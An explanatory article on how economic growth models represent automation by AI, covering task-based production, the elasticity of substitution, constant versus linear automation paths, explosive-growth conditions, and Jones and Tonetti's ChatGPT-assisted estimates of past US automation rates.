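# Economic Growth Models, AI Timelines and the Measurement of Automation

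## How growth models represent automation, and what an AI timeline is

A growth model is a small set of equations that relates what an economy produces to its people, machines and technology, and traces how output changes as these change. Since the late 1990s some economists have written growth models in which much technical progress consists of machines taking over work that people used to do. More recently they have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as the latest such machine. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI reaches a stated threshold of capability, use or economic effect. A model of automation contains a path along which machines take over more and more work, and whether that path is also an AI timeline depends on where it came from.

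### Output, inputs and what is left over

A growth model is built around a production function, a formula that gives total output for any amounts of capital and labour. Capital means machines, buildings and software, and labour means people's work. Economists usually assume that doubling both inputs doubles output, and that markets are competitive, so each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output. The capital share is the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. It averaged 0.35 in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a draft whose numbers are marked as preliminary.

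Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more workers and more capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year in which capital grows by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent. With a capital share of 0.35, the inputs account for 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.7 percentage points, and the other 1.3 points are TFP growth. (The average in the data that Jones and Tonetti use is 1.2 percent a year.) Because TFP growth is a residual, it includes the effects of better machines, better methods and measurement errors, and it does not isolate the effect of automation, let alone AI.

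Any account of automation has to be consistent with two regularities. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, and the capital share was fairly stable over most of the twentieth century. Both held even though steam engines, electric motors and computers took over an enormous amount of work.

### Splitting production into tasks

To represent automation, a model has to divide production into tasks, which are units of work, such as welding a seam or checking an invoice, that a person or a machine can perform. The economist Joseph Zeira published an influential model of this kind in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives a simple form in which one unit of labour produces one unit of a task until someone automates it, after which one unit of capital does the same. The automated share,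 written β, is the fraction of all tasks that machines perform.

Zeira's model conflicts with the two regularities. In the model, the capital share equals β, the automated share of tasks (weighted by importance), and output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − β), where g is the growth rate of general technology. If g is 1.2 percent and automation raises β from one third to one half, the capital share rises with β, and growth rises from 1.8 to 2.4 percent. Neither rose like this in the twentieth century. To explain this, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, so β stays stable. Aghion and colleagues instead changed the assumption about how tasks combine.

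### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one input falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers purchase σ percent more of it relative to the other. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) illustrates an elasticity of zero with left and right shoes, which people buy in pairs whatever the prices. The elasticity between food and other goods is low, so people spent a larger share of their incomes on food when it was scarce.

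A two-task economy shows how much it matters whether σ is above or below one. Total output is (½A^r + ½B^r)^(1/r), where A and B are the amounts of the two tasks and r = (σ − 1)/σ. A and B both start at 1. Machines then take over task A and multiply its output, while people keep doing task B as before.

| Amount of task A (task B stays at 1) | Total output, σ = 0.3 | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 2 |
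|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2.00 | Unlimited |

With σ at 2, progress on one task is enough to raise output without limit, and output would stay above zero even if nobody did task B. With σ below one, task B is essential. Without it output is zero, and however much of task A the machines do, output cannot pass a fixed ceiling. That ceiling is 35 percent above the starting level at σ = 0.3 and twice the starting level at σ = 0.5, and it rises without limit as σ approaches one. Economists use the term "weak links" for essential tasks that improve slowly. Jones gives the example of a desktop computer, which today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s but does not make its owner 100 million times more productive.

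Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They have no direct estimate for tasks, so they rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole, which are almost always below one. One review finds a mean of 0.3, and other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures are an upper bound for σ because they also include firms' ability to move tasks from people to machines when prices change. Computers' share of total income also fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, during a vast expansion of computing power, as one would expect if computing cannot easily replace everything else. This evidence is reasonable support for a σ below one, but much weaker support for 0.3 in particular.

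These models let a machine replace a worker completely within a single task, so choosing a low σ does not mean assuming that AI will be a poor substitute for people. They represent more capable AI as a higher β, and σ describes only how much production still depends on the tasks that have not been automated.

In an economy with 100 workers, 400 machines, a large number of equally important tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula of Aghion and colleagues gives an output of 320 when machines do half of the tasks. Doubling the machines to 800 raises output only to 356 and lowers the capital share from 20 to 11 percent, because machine work has become plentiful and cheap while human work has not. Economists call this pattern, in which spending shifts towards whatever improves slowly, Baumol's cost disease. If the number of machines stays at 400 but they do 60 percent of the tasks, output reaches 400,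 mainly because the same 100 workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, and the capital share rises to 36 percent. Better or more numerous machines lower the capital share and wider automation raises it, so a long period of automation can leave it roughly where it was.

In this economy, automation stops raising output once machines do 80 percent of the tasks and output reaches 500. At that point, each automated task has as many machines as each remaining task has workers. If engineers then learned how to automate another 10 percent of tasks, output would stay at 500 until someone built more machines.

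### Three dates that share one name

Discussions of AI timelines often confuse what machines can do with what they are used for, so it helps to name three separate dates. The capability date is when AI can perform a task. The use date is when firms or households start using it for that task. The growth date is when the consequences appear in national statistics, for instance when output growth passes 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for "explosive growth".

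Most surveys of AI researchers ask when AI will reach a given capability. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and told them to "think feasibility, not adoption". The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possibility they raise is that respondents forecast adoption when asked about occupations, despite the instruction.

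Definitions have since become more exact, but the problem remains. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May 2026, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its threshold. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, and the median among superforecasters (forecasters with exceptional records) was 2047. Both forecasts are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, so a system could qualify and still be too expensive for most employers to want.

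In a task model, the use date depends on cost. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, which depends on the wage, the rental price of capital and how good the machine is. Suppose a clerk earns $40 an hour and checks 20 invoices, at $2 each, while a machine that rents for $10 an hour checks 4, at $2.50 each. The firm keeps the clerk, although the machine can do the work. If the clerk's wage rises above $50, the firm switches to the machine, even though the machine has not improved. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the rewritten edition of their survey, Trammell and Korinek (2023) reason that if machines that can do all work are possible at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. The use date could come decades after the capability date.

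The growth date can also come after the use date. Jones and Tonetti point out that if automation is gradual, a firm switches from worker to machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to TFP. The gain comes in later years, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. But if a new AI system suddenly made a task much cheaper, part of the gain would come with the switch, and this exception may matter more for AI than it did for tractors.

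Forecasters who agreed on when AI would reach given capabilities could still disagree about when economic growth would accelerate. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and skilled forecasters to forecast economic outcomes under three fixed scenarios for what AI can do by 2030. They stressed that the scenarios described capabilities, not adoption. Most of the experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different views of how fast AI would advance.

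A growth model covers one part of this chain, the step from use to growth. Given a path for β, a value for σ and a rule for how capital accumulates, it gives output year by year. Working back from use to capability requires a further assumption about costs and adoption, and many models assume there is no gap between the two. Aghion and colleagues divide tasks into those that are automated and those that are not, with no category for tasks that machines could do but don't yet do. Trammell and Korinek distinguish "automatable" tasks from the rest, but in their task model firms use machines for every automatable task as long as capital is abundant enough, so the capability date and the use date again coincide.

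### What "a constant fraction each year" means

A common assumption about the path of β is that a constant fraction of tasks becomes automated each year. In the growth literature, this means a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do, not a fixed number of percentage points of all tasks. That fraction is the automation rate, x. If x is constant, the human share of tasks shrinks exponentially. The table shows how quickly the two readings diverge, starting from an economy in which machines do half of all tasks and applying 2 percent a year under each. This is close to the rate that Jones and Tonetti measure for US private business since 1950.

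| Year | Automated share, adding 2 percentage points of all tasks a year | Automated share, automating 2 percent of remaining tasks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 60% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 70% | 59.1% |
| 15 | 80% | 63.1% |
| 20 | 90% | 66.6% |
| 25 | 100% | 69.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 72.7% |

If half of tasks are already automated, adding two percentage points a year automates the rest in 25 years. At a constant automation rate of 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year, machines reach 90 percent of tasks only after about 80 years and 99 percent after about 194, and they never reach all of them. Part of the difference arises because 2 percent of the remaining half is only one percentage point in the first year. Adding one point a year makes the first-year gains equal, but it still automates every task by year 50, when the constant automation rate has brought machines to 82 percent.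 Adding two points a year implies an automation rate that rises from 4 percent in the first year to 20 percent when a tenth of tasks remain and 100 percent in the last year.

Either path also depends on the list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti hold the list fixed and count a new way of working as a new procedure for an old task, so tilling the soil remains one task whether it is done with a hand tool or a satellite-guided tractor. Trammell and Korinek warn that anyone who extrapolates from a list of today's tasks may badly underestimate the distance to full automation, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing.

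### An output of the model, or an input?

Aghion and colleagues use a constant automation rate because the resulting path of β makes human work more productive at a steady exponential pace, as steady growth requires. They considered deriving the speed of automation from research effort, but set the idea aside because "we do not have adequate knowledge on how to make these assumptions". The speed is therefore an input to their model, chosen for its mathematical consequences, and any date computed from the model depends on the rate they chose.

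Jones and Tonetti go further by calculating the automation rate within the model. In the forward-looking part of their paper, firms automate a task when machines become cheaper than people, and machines improve as research accumulates. The calculation depends on an assumed curve that ranks tasks by how well machines do them relative to people. They fit the curve to capital shares and automated shares at four dates between 1950 and 2023. Because past data cannot determine how the curve ends, they try three endings, including one in which people keep 3 percent of tasks permanently. Readers of any model of this kind therefore need to know whether it assumes or calculates the speed of automation and, if it calculates it, how much the result depends on the assumed curve.

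## What theory shows when the path of automation is assumed

In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, wider automation raises growth through investment. People save part of the economy's output and turn it into machines. The machines raise output, and part of the increase is turned into more machines. Each round is smaller than the last because more machines share the same number of workers, but the rounds shrink more slowly if machines can do more of the tasks. This effect produces the term 1/(1 − β) in his growth formula, which the historical record does not support.

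In Zeira's production function, the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one. Later models keep his tasks but change σ, the path of the automated share of tasks (β), or both. Their results range from permanent 2 percent growth to infinite output at a finite date.

### Steady growth from a constant automation rate

Aghion and colleagues set σ below one. Capital K spreads evenly over the automated tasks and labour L evenly over the others, so output is

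Y = [β(K/β)^r + (1 − β)(L/(1 − β))^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Because r is negative, the capital term shrinks towards zero as machines become plentiful, and output approaches

Y = L × (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)).

If the share of tasks that people do falls by half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which doubles output. Output also rises because half as many tasks limit it, and the size of this second gain depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, it doubles output again, to four times the original level. At σ = 0.3, it adds another 35 percent, bringing output to 2.7 times the original level.

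If the automation rate x is constant, the human share of tasks shrinks by the same proportion every year, and output grows at a steady x/(1 − σ). An automation rate of 1.4 percent and a σ of 0.3 give growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the US average of the last 150 years. Output grows even though nobody gets better at any single task and the workforce stays the same size, because the same people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. In the full model, capital is never so plentiful that it stops mattering, but it ends up growing in step with output, and the long-run growth rate is the same. In a simulation that starts with no automation, the capital share of income climbs from zero to about one third and stays there. Workers still receive two thirds of national income for a vanishing fraction of the tasks, because the automated tasks have become cheap.

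This fits the record much better than Zeira's version does, but Aghion and colleagues chose the path of β to get that fit. It also works only if automation is the sole form of technical progress, which they call "too extreme" since machines also keep improving at tasks they already do. Once general technology improves as well, growth is usually no longer steady. In one of their simulations, technology improves by 2 percent a year while β follows whatever path keeps the capital share constant, and growth speeds up. In another, thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years of none, which produces ups and downs that look a little like recent US data. In their slides on this work, they acknowledge that automation arrives at "just the right rate" in the version where machines do research.

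The formula x/(1 − σ) is hard to get a date from because many pairs of x and σ give the same growth but imply very different futures for work.

| σ | Automation rate that gives 2 percent growth | Years for machines to go from 50 to 90 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 114 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 160 |
| 0.7 | 0.6% | 267 |

All of these economies grow at 2 percent, so the growth rate alone does not distinguish them. Growth never accelerates in any of them, and machines never automate every task. Both results follow from the assumption that x is constant, so the model is not evidence for either.

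### Task difficulty and the growth of computing power

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, offer a reason beyond convenience to assume a constant x. In their model, tasks differ in complexity, which they would prefer to measure by the computing a machine needs to do them. At any moment, machines can do every task below a frontier of complexity and none above it. The frontier rises exponentially at a rate g, much as computing power has. How β changes then depends on how many tasks lie at each level of complexity.

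Suppose task complexity follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long upper tail and which economists often use to model large fortunes. The fraction of tasks more complex than some level i is then i^(−λ), where a larger λ means a thinner tail. Each doubling of the frontier automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks. The automation rate is therefore constant at λ × g, where g is the frontier's growth rate, and some tasks always remain for people.

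If the frontier doubles every two years, as in Moore's law for computer chips, an automation rate of 1 percent a year requires the Pareto tail to have a λ of about 0.03. A tenfold increase in computing power would then automate only about 6 percent of the remaining tasks, and going from 50 to 90 percent of tasks would take 80 doublings, or about 10^24 times as much computing power. Korinek and Suh also mention that the computing power behind leading AI systems has doubled roughly every six months. With the same tail, that growth would raise the automation rate to 4 percent a year. So even if the Pareto shape is right, x stays constant only while computing power grows at a constant rate, and Korinek and Suh assumed the 1 percent rate for their simulation rather than measuring it.

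Their alternative is a distribution of task complexity with an upper limit. They reason that a human brain has finite computing capacity and so cannot perform tasks of unlimited complexity. In the version they simulate, the share of all tasks that are automated rises by a fixed number of percentage points each year until machines can do everything, which is the other reading of "a constant fraction each year". The choice between the two readings therefore depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can be.

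With a starting share of 61 percent, the line rises by about two points a year in the "baseline" scenario and reaches AGI (here AI that can do every task people can) after 20 years. In the "aggressive" scenario, it rises by about eight points a year and reaches AGI after five. Both timelines come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The model takes these dates as given and works out the economic effects. Korinek's plain-language account, *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), acknowledges this and names the distribution of task complexity as the main difference between the scenarios.

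In Korinek and Suh's model, output grows at about 2 percent a year and wages keep up when the automation rate is 1 percent and σ is 0.5. In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise a little, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18 percent a year. In a mixed scenario, a burst of automation is followed by slow automation of the remaining tasks. Wages also collapse, but they start to recover around year nine, when there are enough new machines to make human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh suggest that the slow phase could have legal or cultural causes, since a society may decide to keep human priests and judges even if machines could do their work.

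They also find that the formula x/(1 − σ) fails when automation is too fast, a limit Aghion and colleagues had noted only in passing. Newly automated tasks need machines, which have to be funded from savings. With the paper's parameter values, the formula holds for automation rates up to 9 percent a year. Above that rate, investment cannot keep pace, and faster automation lowers wage growth. Above 18 percent, wages stagnate in the long run, even though some tasks always remain for people.

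All of this assumes a fixed list of tasks. If people also keep inventing new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo propose, automation can go on indefinitely while β stays flat. For example, if an economy has 100 tasks, half of them automated, and machines take over one more, two new human tasks bring β back to one half. Someone who measured only β would therefore miss this automation.

Korinek and Suh reply that new tasks are mostly new combinations of old ones. "Prompt engineering" is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. In their view, the list of tasks does not change if one divides work finely enough. Trammell and Korinek add that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do any task invented later. This seems right once machines match every human ability. The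 argument is weaker before then, because a machine that can do most of the steps in a new job may still need a person for the rest.

### When growth accelerates without limit

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) explains the mechanism shared by models that produce explosive growth. An input is "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people can invest output in machines. Technology is partly accumulable because richer and larger societies do more research. Labour was accumulable for most of history, when more food meant more surviving children. Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, and better technology raises it further, since any number of factories can use the same idea. When all three inputs are accumulable, higher output increases each of them, which raises output again, and growth accelerates.

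According to Davidson, this loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Growth in the leading economies has been roughly constant since. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into AI systems much as it once turned output into people.

The historical part of this argument is suggestive at best. Davidson cites a comparison of five regions that were isolated from one another until about 1500. Their ranking by technology at that point matched their ranking by population some 11,500 years earlier. But the sample is small, and Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate. Many economic historians prefer to attribute the record to a single large change around the Industrial Revolution, which would weaken the case for expecting another acceleration. Davidson's theoretical point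 is stronger. Most models that produce steady exponential growth need some parameter to have exactly the right value, and if it is slightly off, growth explodes or dies away. Steady growth is therefore a less natural default than the past century and a half might suggest, although Davidson thinks it is also quite plausible that growth will stagnate as populations stop growing.

#### Full automation of goods

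Once machines do every task, output is Y = AK, where K is the stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output grows at the rate g + sA − δ, where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output that people save and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. As A rises, growth accelerates without limit, although it is finite in any given year.

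The 18 percent growth rate in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios rests on an A of 0.5, a δ of 10 percent and an implied saving rate of 56 percent of output. If households saved 25 percent, the same fully automated economy would grow at 2.5 percent a year. If A also improves by 2 percent a year, growth in the low-saving economy begins at 4.5 percent and takes about 56 years to reach the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth, while growth in the high-saving economy begins at 20 percent and takes about 15 years. Trammell and Korinek would reasonably object that A is likely to improve much faster once machines are the only input worth improving. Still, even with every task automated from the outset, the date of explosive growth depends on figures that the theory does not supply.

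Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) shows a similar sensitivity. It calculates the saving rate at which a growing stock of digital workers would push growth above 30 percent without any technical progress. That rate depends on the cost of an AI system that does one person's work, which they put at about $15,000, based on the price of computing hardware and an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 percent is enough, which is ordinary for Western countries. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, which is also a serious estimate, the cost is ten times higher and people would have to save all of their income. Falling hardware prices would lower the required saving rate over time, while including the price of robots, which the estimate omits, would raise it.

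Natural resources could slow such an economy down. Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that receives 10 percent of income and hold technology constant, and growth stops even in the scenario with the long tail of human tasks. Trammell and Korinek let technology improve and give the resource 5 percent of income. Growth is then constant in the long run instead of accelerating, but full automation raises it more than tenfold. If technology grows at 1.2 percent a year, their formula gives long-run growth of 1.8 percent without full automation and 24 percent with it.

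#### Full automation of research

Suppose instead that machines do all the research while people are still essential for producing goods. Trammell and Korinek show that the outcome depends mainly on how much a 1 percent increase in research effort improves technology in the long run. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this figure at about one third of a percent for the US economy. At that rate, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output and the number of research machines by 1 percent. The extra machines improve technology by another third of a percent, the next round adds a ninth, and so on, so the total improvement, including the first 1 percent, approaches 1.5 percent. If the figure were above 1 percent, each round would be larger than the last and output would become infinite at a finite date. Infinite output is impossible, so in practice growth would accelerate until something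 outside the model stopped it.

One third is an average of widely varying estimates. Trammell and Korinek arrive at about five for semiconductors and above one for the efficiency of AI software. They also discuss an estimate of three fifths for the whole economy, which allows for a possible decline in average ability as more people become researchers. Copies of the best AI system would avoid this decline. But some experiments can only happen one after another, however many researchers there are, and AI research may run short of the information that comes from real economic activity. Aghion and colleagues add that very rapid innovation could discourage further innovation, since an inventor profits only until the next invention arrives.

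Even a loop that eventually dies out could cause a temporary surge in research, which might last long enough to yield ways of automating production as well. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software matched the brain in ability and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling every ten months.

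#### Partial automation when σ is one

Growth can also explode when people still do some of the work, provided that σ is exactly one (the Cobb-Douglas case), as in Zeira's model. In Korinek and Suh's version, growth explodes if the automated share of research tasks, multiplied by the returns to research and divided by the human share of goods tasks, is greater than one. With returns of one third and fully automated research, machines have to do more than about two thirds of goods production. With half of research automated, they have to do more than five sixths. The original proof, in a chapter by Aghion and colleagues, has a mistake in its last step, but the result stands. Philip Trammell has supplied a correct proof, and Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter links to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

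It is less clear whether the result applies to real economies. If σ is even slightly below one, as most of the evidence suggests, the tasks that people still do eventually limit output, and partial automation cannot cause explosive growth. Jones concludes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of these weak links. Even an automated task can remain a weak link. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and are constrained by the laws of thermodynamics. If generating electricity is essential and hard to improve, it can limit growth even when machines run the plants.

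### Large gains that do not last

Partial automation can still produce a very large one-time increase in output. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an economy that spreads its inputs evenly over all tasks. They then suppose that machines supply unlimited amounts of all but a fraction f of the tasks, and that all the old inputs move to that fraction. Output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)). The same expression underlies the steady growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues, which spreads the gain over centuries.

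| Share of tasks that machines cannot do | Output multiplies by, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 10 |
| 25% | 7.2 | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 27 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 5% | 72 | 400 | 21,700 |

Whether a 27-fold gain counts as explosive growth depends on how long it takes. Over ten years it is growth of 39 percent a year, over 30 years 12 percent, and over 80 years 4 percent. The gain also depends on unlimited machine work. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if machines did only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

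The blog post *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* makes the same argument using a simulation model that Davidson published in 2023, changed only by adding a ceiling on the share of tasks that AI can ever automate. With a ceiling of 80 percent, growth peaked at 44 percent a year and stayed above 10 percent for about 14 years. With a ceiling of 60 percent, it peaked at 23 percent and stayed above 10 percent for about ten years. With a ceiling of 20 percent, it never reached 10 percent. In every case with a ceiling, the remaining human tasks eventually brought growth back down. These results are a good answer to the claim that a few bottlenecks rule out explosive growth. But the peaks are so high because the model takes AI from minor uses to its ceiling quickly, and anyone who doubts that speed has no reason to accept them.

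Growth depends on the shape of the automation path as well as its length. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year and σ is 0.5. Automation adds 4 percent a year to output when people still do half of the tasks, 20 percent when they do a tenth, and 40 percent when they do a twentieth. The higher rates require investment to keep up, which Korinek and Suh's speed limit makes doubtful. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that even slow automation ends in very fast growth, because the last tasks are the most valuable ones to automate. With a constant x, growth would stay at 4 percent throughout.

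### Objections that are really about speed

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections to explosive growth and judge each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent it. They estimate about even odds of explosive growth this century if AGI arrives this century. They rightly warn against multiplying the nine probabilities as if they were independent. Several of the objections, including human preferences for human work and the difficulty of making AI reliable, imply that people will keep doing some fraction of tasks. These objections are all more serious if σ is low.

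Their optimism is open to question here. They regard a σ of one third as conservative because estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour in the US economy run from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates are only an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks, and Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. With σ at one third and a quarter of tasks left to people, output rises eightfold, so growth averages 30 percent a year only if the whole gain arrives within eight years.

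Several other objections also concern time. The most direct is that automation could take a long time because some tasks need far more computing power and data than others. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that a 10,000-fold rise in output over 80 years would not be explosive, since growth would average about 12 percent a year. To average 30 percent, the rise would have to happen within about 35 years. They think 30 to 40 years is the slowest plausible transition, but this estimate comes from forecasts of how much computing power full automation will take, not from growth theory.

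Much the same is true of land and energy. Only about 1.5 percent of habitable land is built up, which leaves room for output to grow perhaps a hundredfold without using land more efficiently. That is enough for nearly 18 years of growth at 30 percent a year, so land does not prevent explosive growth if automation is quick.

They compare regulating AI to Britain's restrictions on textile machinery. From the 1780s Britain banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad, and the government had abandoned the bans by the 1840s. The comparison supports the view that a ban by one country won't fully contain a technology. But half a century of imperfect restrictions could still delay the acceleration of growth considerably.

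One objection to the idea that AI will speed up growth is that electricity, cars and computers changed a great deal without raising the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that none of these let an economy produce labour at will. That is a fair answer for AI that replaces nearly all human work, but the earlier technologies look like a better guide to AI that replaces half of it.

### What bears on a date

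The results about explosive growth are all conditional on an assumed level of automation, and they would be equally true if full automation came in 2035 or in 2335. They are useful for judging what would follow from a given AI timeline, and for ruling out some careless arguments, such as the idea that growth must stay near 2 percent as long as any task still requires humans. Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth are also conditional on automation, and most of the uncertainty about dates is about when that condition will be met.

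Two parts of the theory bear on timing. One is how the cost of a machine compares with the cost of a worker. Suppose a machine that could replace a worker entirely costs ten times as much as the worker. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after about 116 years. If its cost instead halves every two and a half years, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu estimate for computing hardware, this takes about eight years. The theory explains why the machine's price matters, but the date depends almost entirely on how fast that price falls.

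The other is the distribution of task difficulty, combined with the growth of computing power. Researchers can measure the growth fairly well, but the distribution is much harder to measure. Its upper end determines whether automation ever finishes, and it consists of tasks no machine has yet done.

Watching automation from year to year may not help much either. Suppose two economies both start with Korinek and Suh's automated share of 61 percent and automate 0.39 percentage points of all tasks in the first year. In the first economy, task difficulty has a Pareto tail and x stays at 1 percent. In the second, difficulty has an upper limit and the share keeps rising by 0.39 points a year. After 20 years machines do 67.9 percent of tasks in the first economy and 68.6 percent in the second, and no existing measure of the automated share is precise enough to detect that gap. With σ at 0.5, growth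 is then 2 percent in the first and 2.5 percent in the second. After 100 years the second economy has automated everything, while people still do 14 percent of the tasks in the first.

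## How fast tasks were automated in the past

Twenty years is too short a period to tell a constant automation rate (x) from a steady rise in the automated share of tasks (β), but seventy years might be long enough. However, no statistical agency counts tasks, so anyone calculating x has to decide which tasks make up an industry and which were already automated in 1950.

### A history compiled with ChatGPT

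Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, but expected that keeping the assistants' judgements consistent would take a lot of work. They instead used ChatGPT's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports on what it finds. The slides for their *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) describe its role as that of a specialist historian and mention Google's Gemini as a cross-check.

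ChatGPT first lists 100 to 150 tasks that are essential to a sector. Each must be a task that a person could do in principle and that the industry has needed throughout the period. The prompt for motor vehicles includes engine assembly and tyre attachment as examples, and excludes tasks that began after 1950. ChatGPT then estimates how far each task had been automated at dates about ten years apart, with percentages for partial automation. It must use empirical sources on the industry and ignore models from growth economics, which should stop it from simply repeating the theory. β is the simple average of the percentages.

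For the US private business sector, the results look like this. The last two columns follow from the automated shares.

| Period | β at the start | β at the end | Percentage points of all tasks per year | Automation rate x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1975 | 33% | 55% | 0.88 | 1.6% |
| 1975–2000 | 55% | 72% | 0.68 | 1.9% |
| 2000–2023 | 72% | 81% | 0.39 | 1.7% |

The yearly gain in percentage points fell by more than half, while x barely changed. By these numbers, growth theorists' usual assumption describes the past 70 years well.

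A fairer test is to compare it with other simple curves. The table below compares three curves that pass through the shares for 1950 and 2023 with the estimates for the two dates in between. One is the S-curve (a logistic function), which people often use to describe how a technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

| Curve from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023 | β in 1975 (estimate: 55%) | β in 2000 (estimate: 72%) | Year in which β reaches 99% |
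|---|---|---|---|
| Constant automation rate | 56% | 72% | about 2195 |
| S-curve | 51% | 68% | about 2130 |
| Straight line | 49% | 66% | about 2050 |

The constant automation rate fits best. Its largest error is 1.5 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the S-curve and 6 for the straight line. But the comparison uses only two dates, 1975 and 2000, and 4 points is six tasks in a list of 150. If ChatGPT overestimated automation by that much at both dates, the S-curve would fit better, and the projected date of near-complete automation would be 65 years earlier. The choice between 2050 and 2195 therefore depends on whether ChatGPT's estimates of past automation are accurate to within a few tasks.

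### Differences between sectors

Jones and Tonetti also measured automation in five narrower sectors. The last column of this table shows how long it would take, at each sector's average rate, for the share of private business tasks done by people to fall from 19 percent, its level in 2023, to 1 percent.

| Sector | Period | Average x | Years to go from 19 to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6% | 184 |
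| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7% | 173 |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0% | 147 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4% | 123 |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2% | 92 |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2% | 70 |

"Computers" here means the industry that makes computers and electronic products, so 4.2 percent is how fast machines took over the work of making electronics, not how fast computers took over work elsewhere. "Software" means the publishing industry, which includes software publishers. The range from 1.6 to 4.2 percent is still wide. An economy that automated everything as fast as electronics factories did would finish more than a century before one that continued at the private business rate.

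Within sectors, the automation rate x varied over time. In software it rose substantially over the three decades and was above 4 percent in the last, so it must have averaged less than 3 percent in the first two. In retail it fell below 1 percent in at least one decade, so it averaged about 2 percent or more in the rest. The rate for the whole economy is steady partly because changes like these cancel out.

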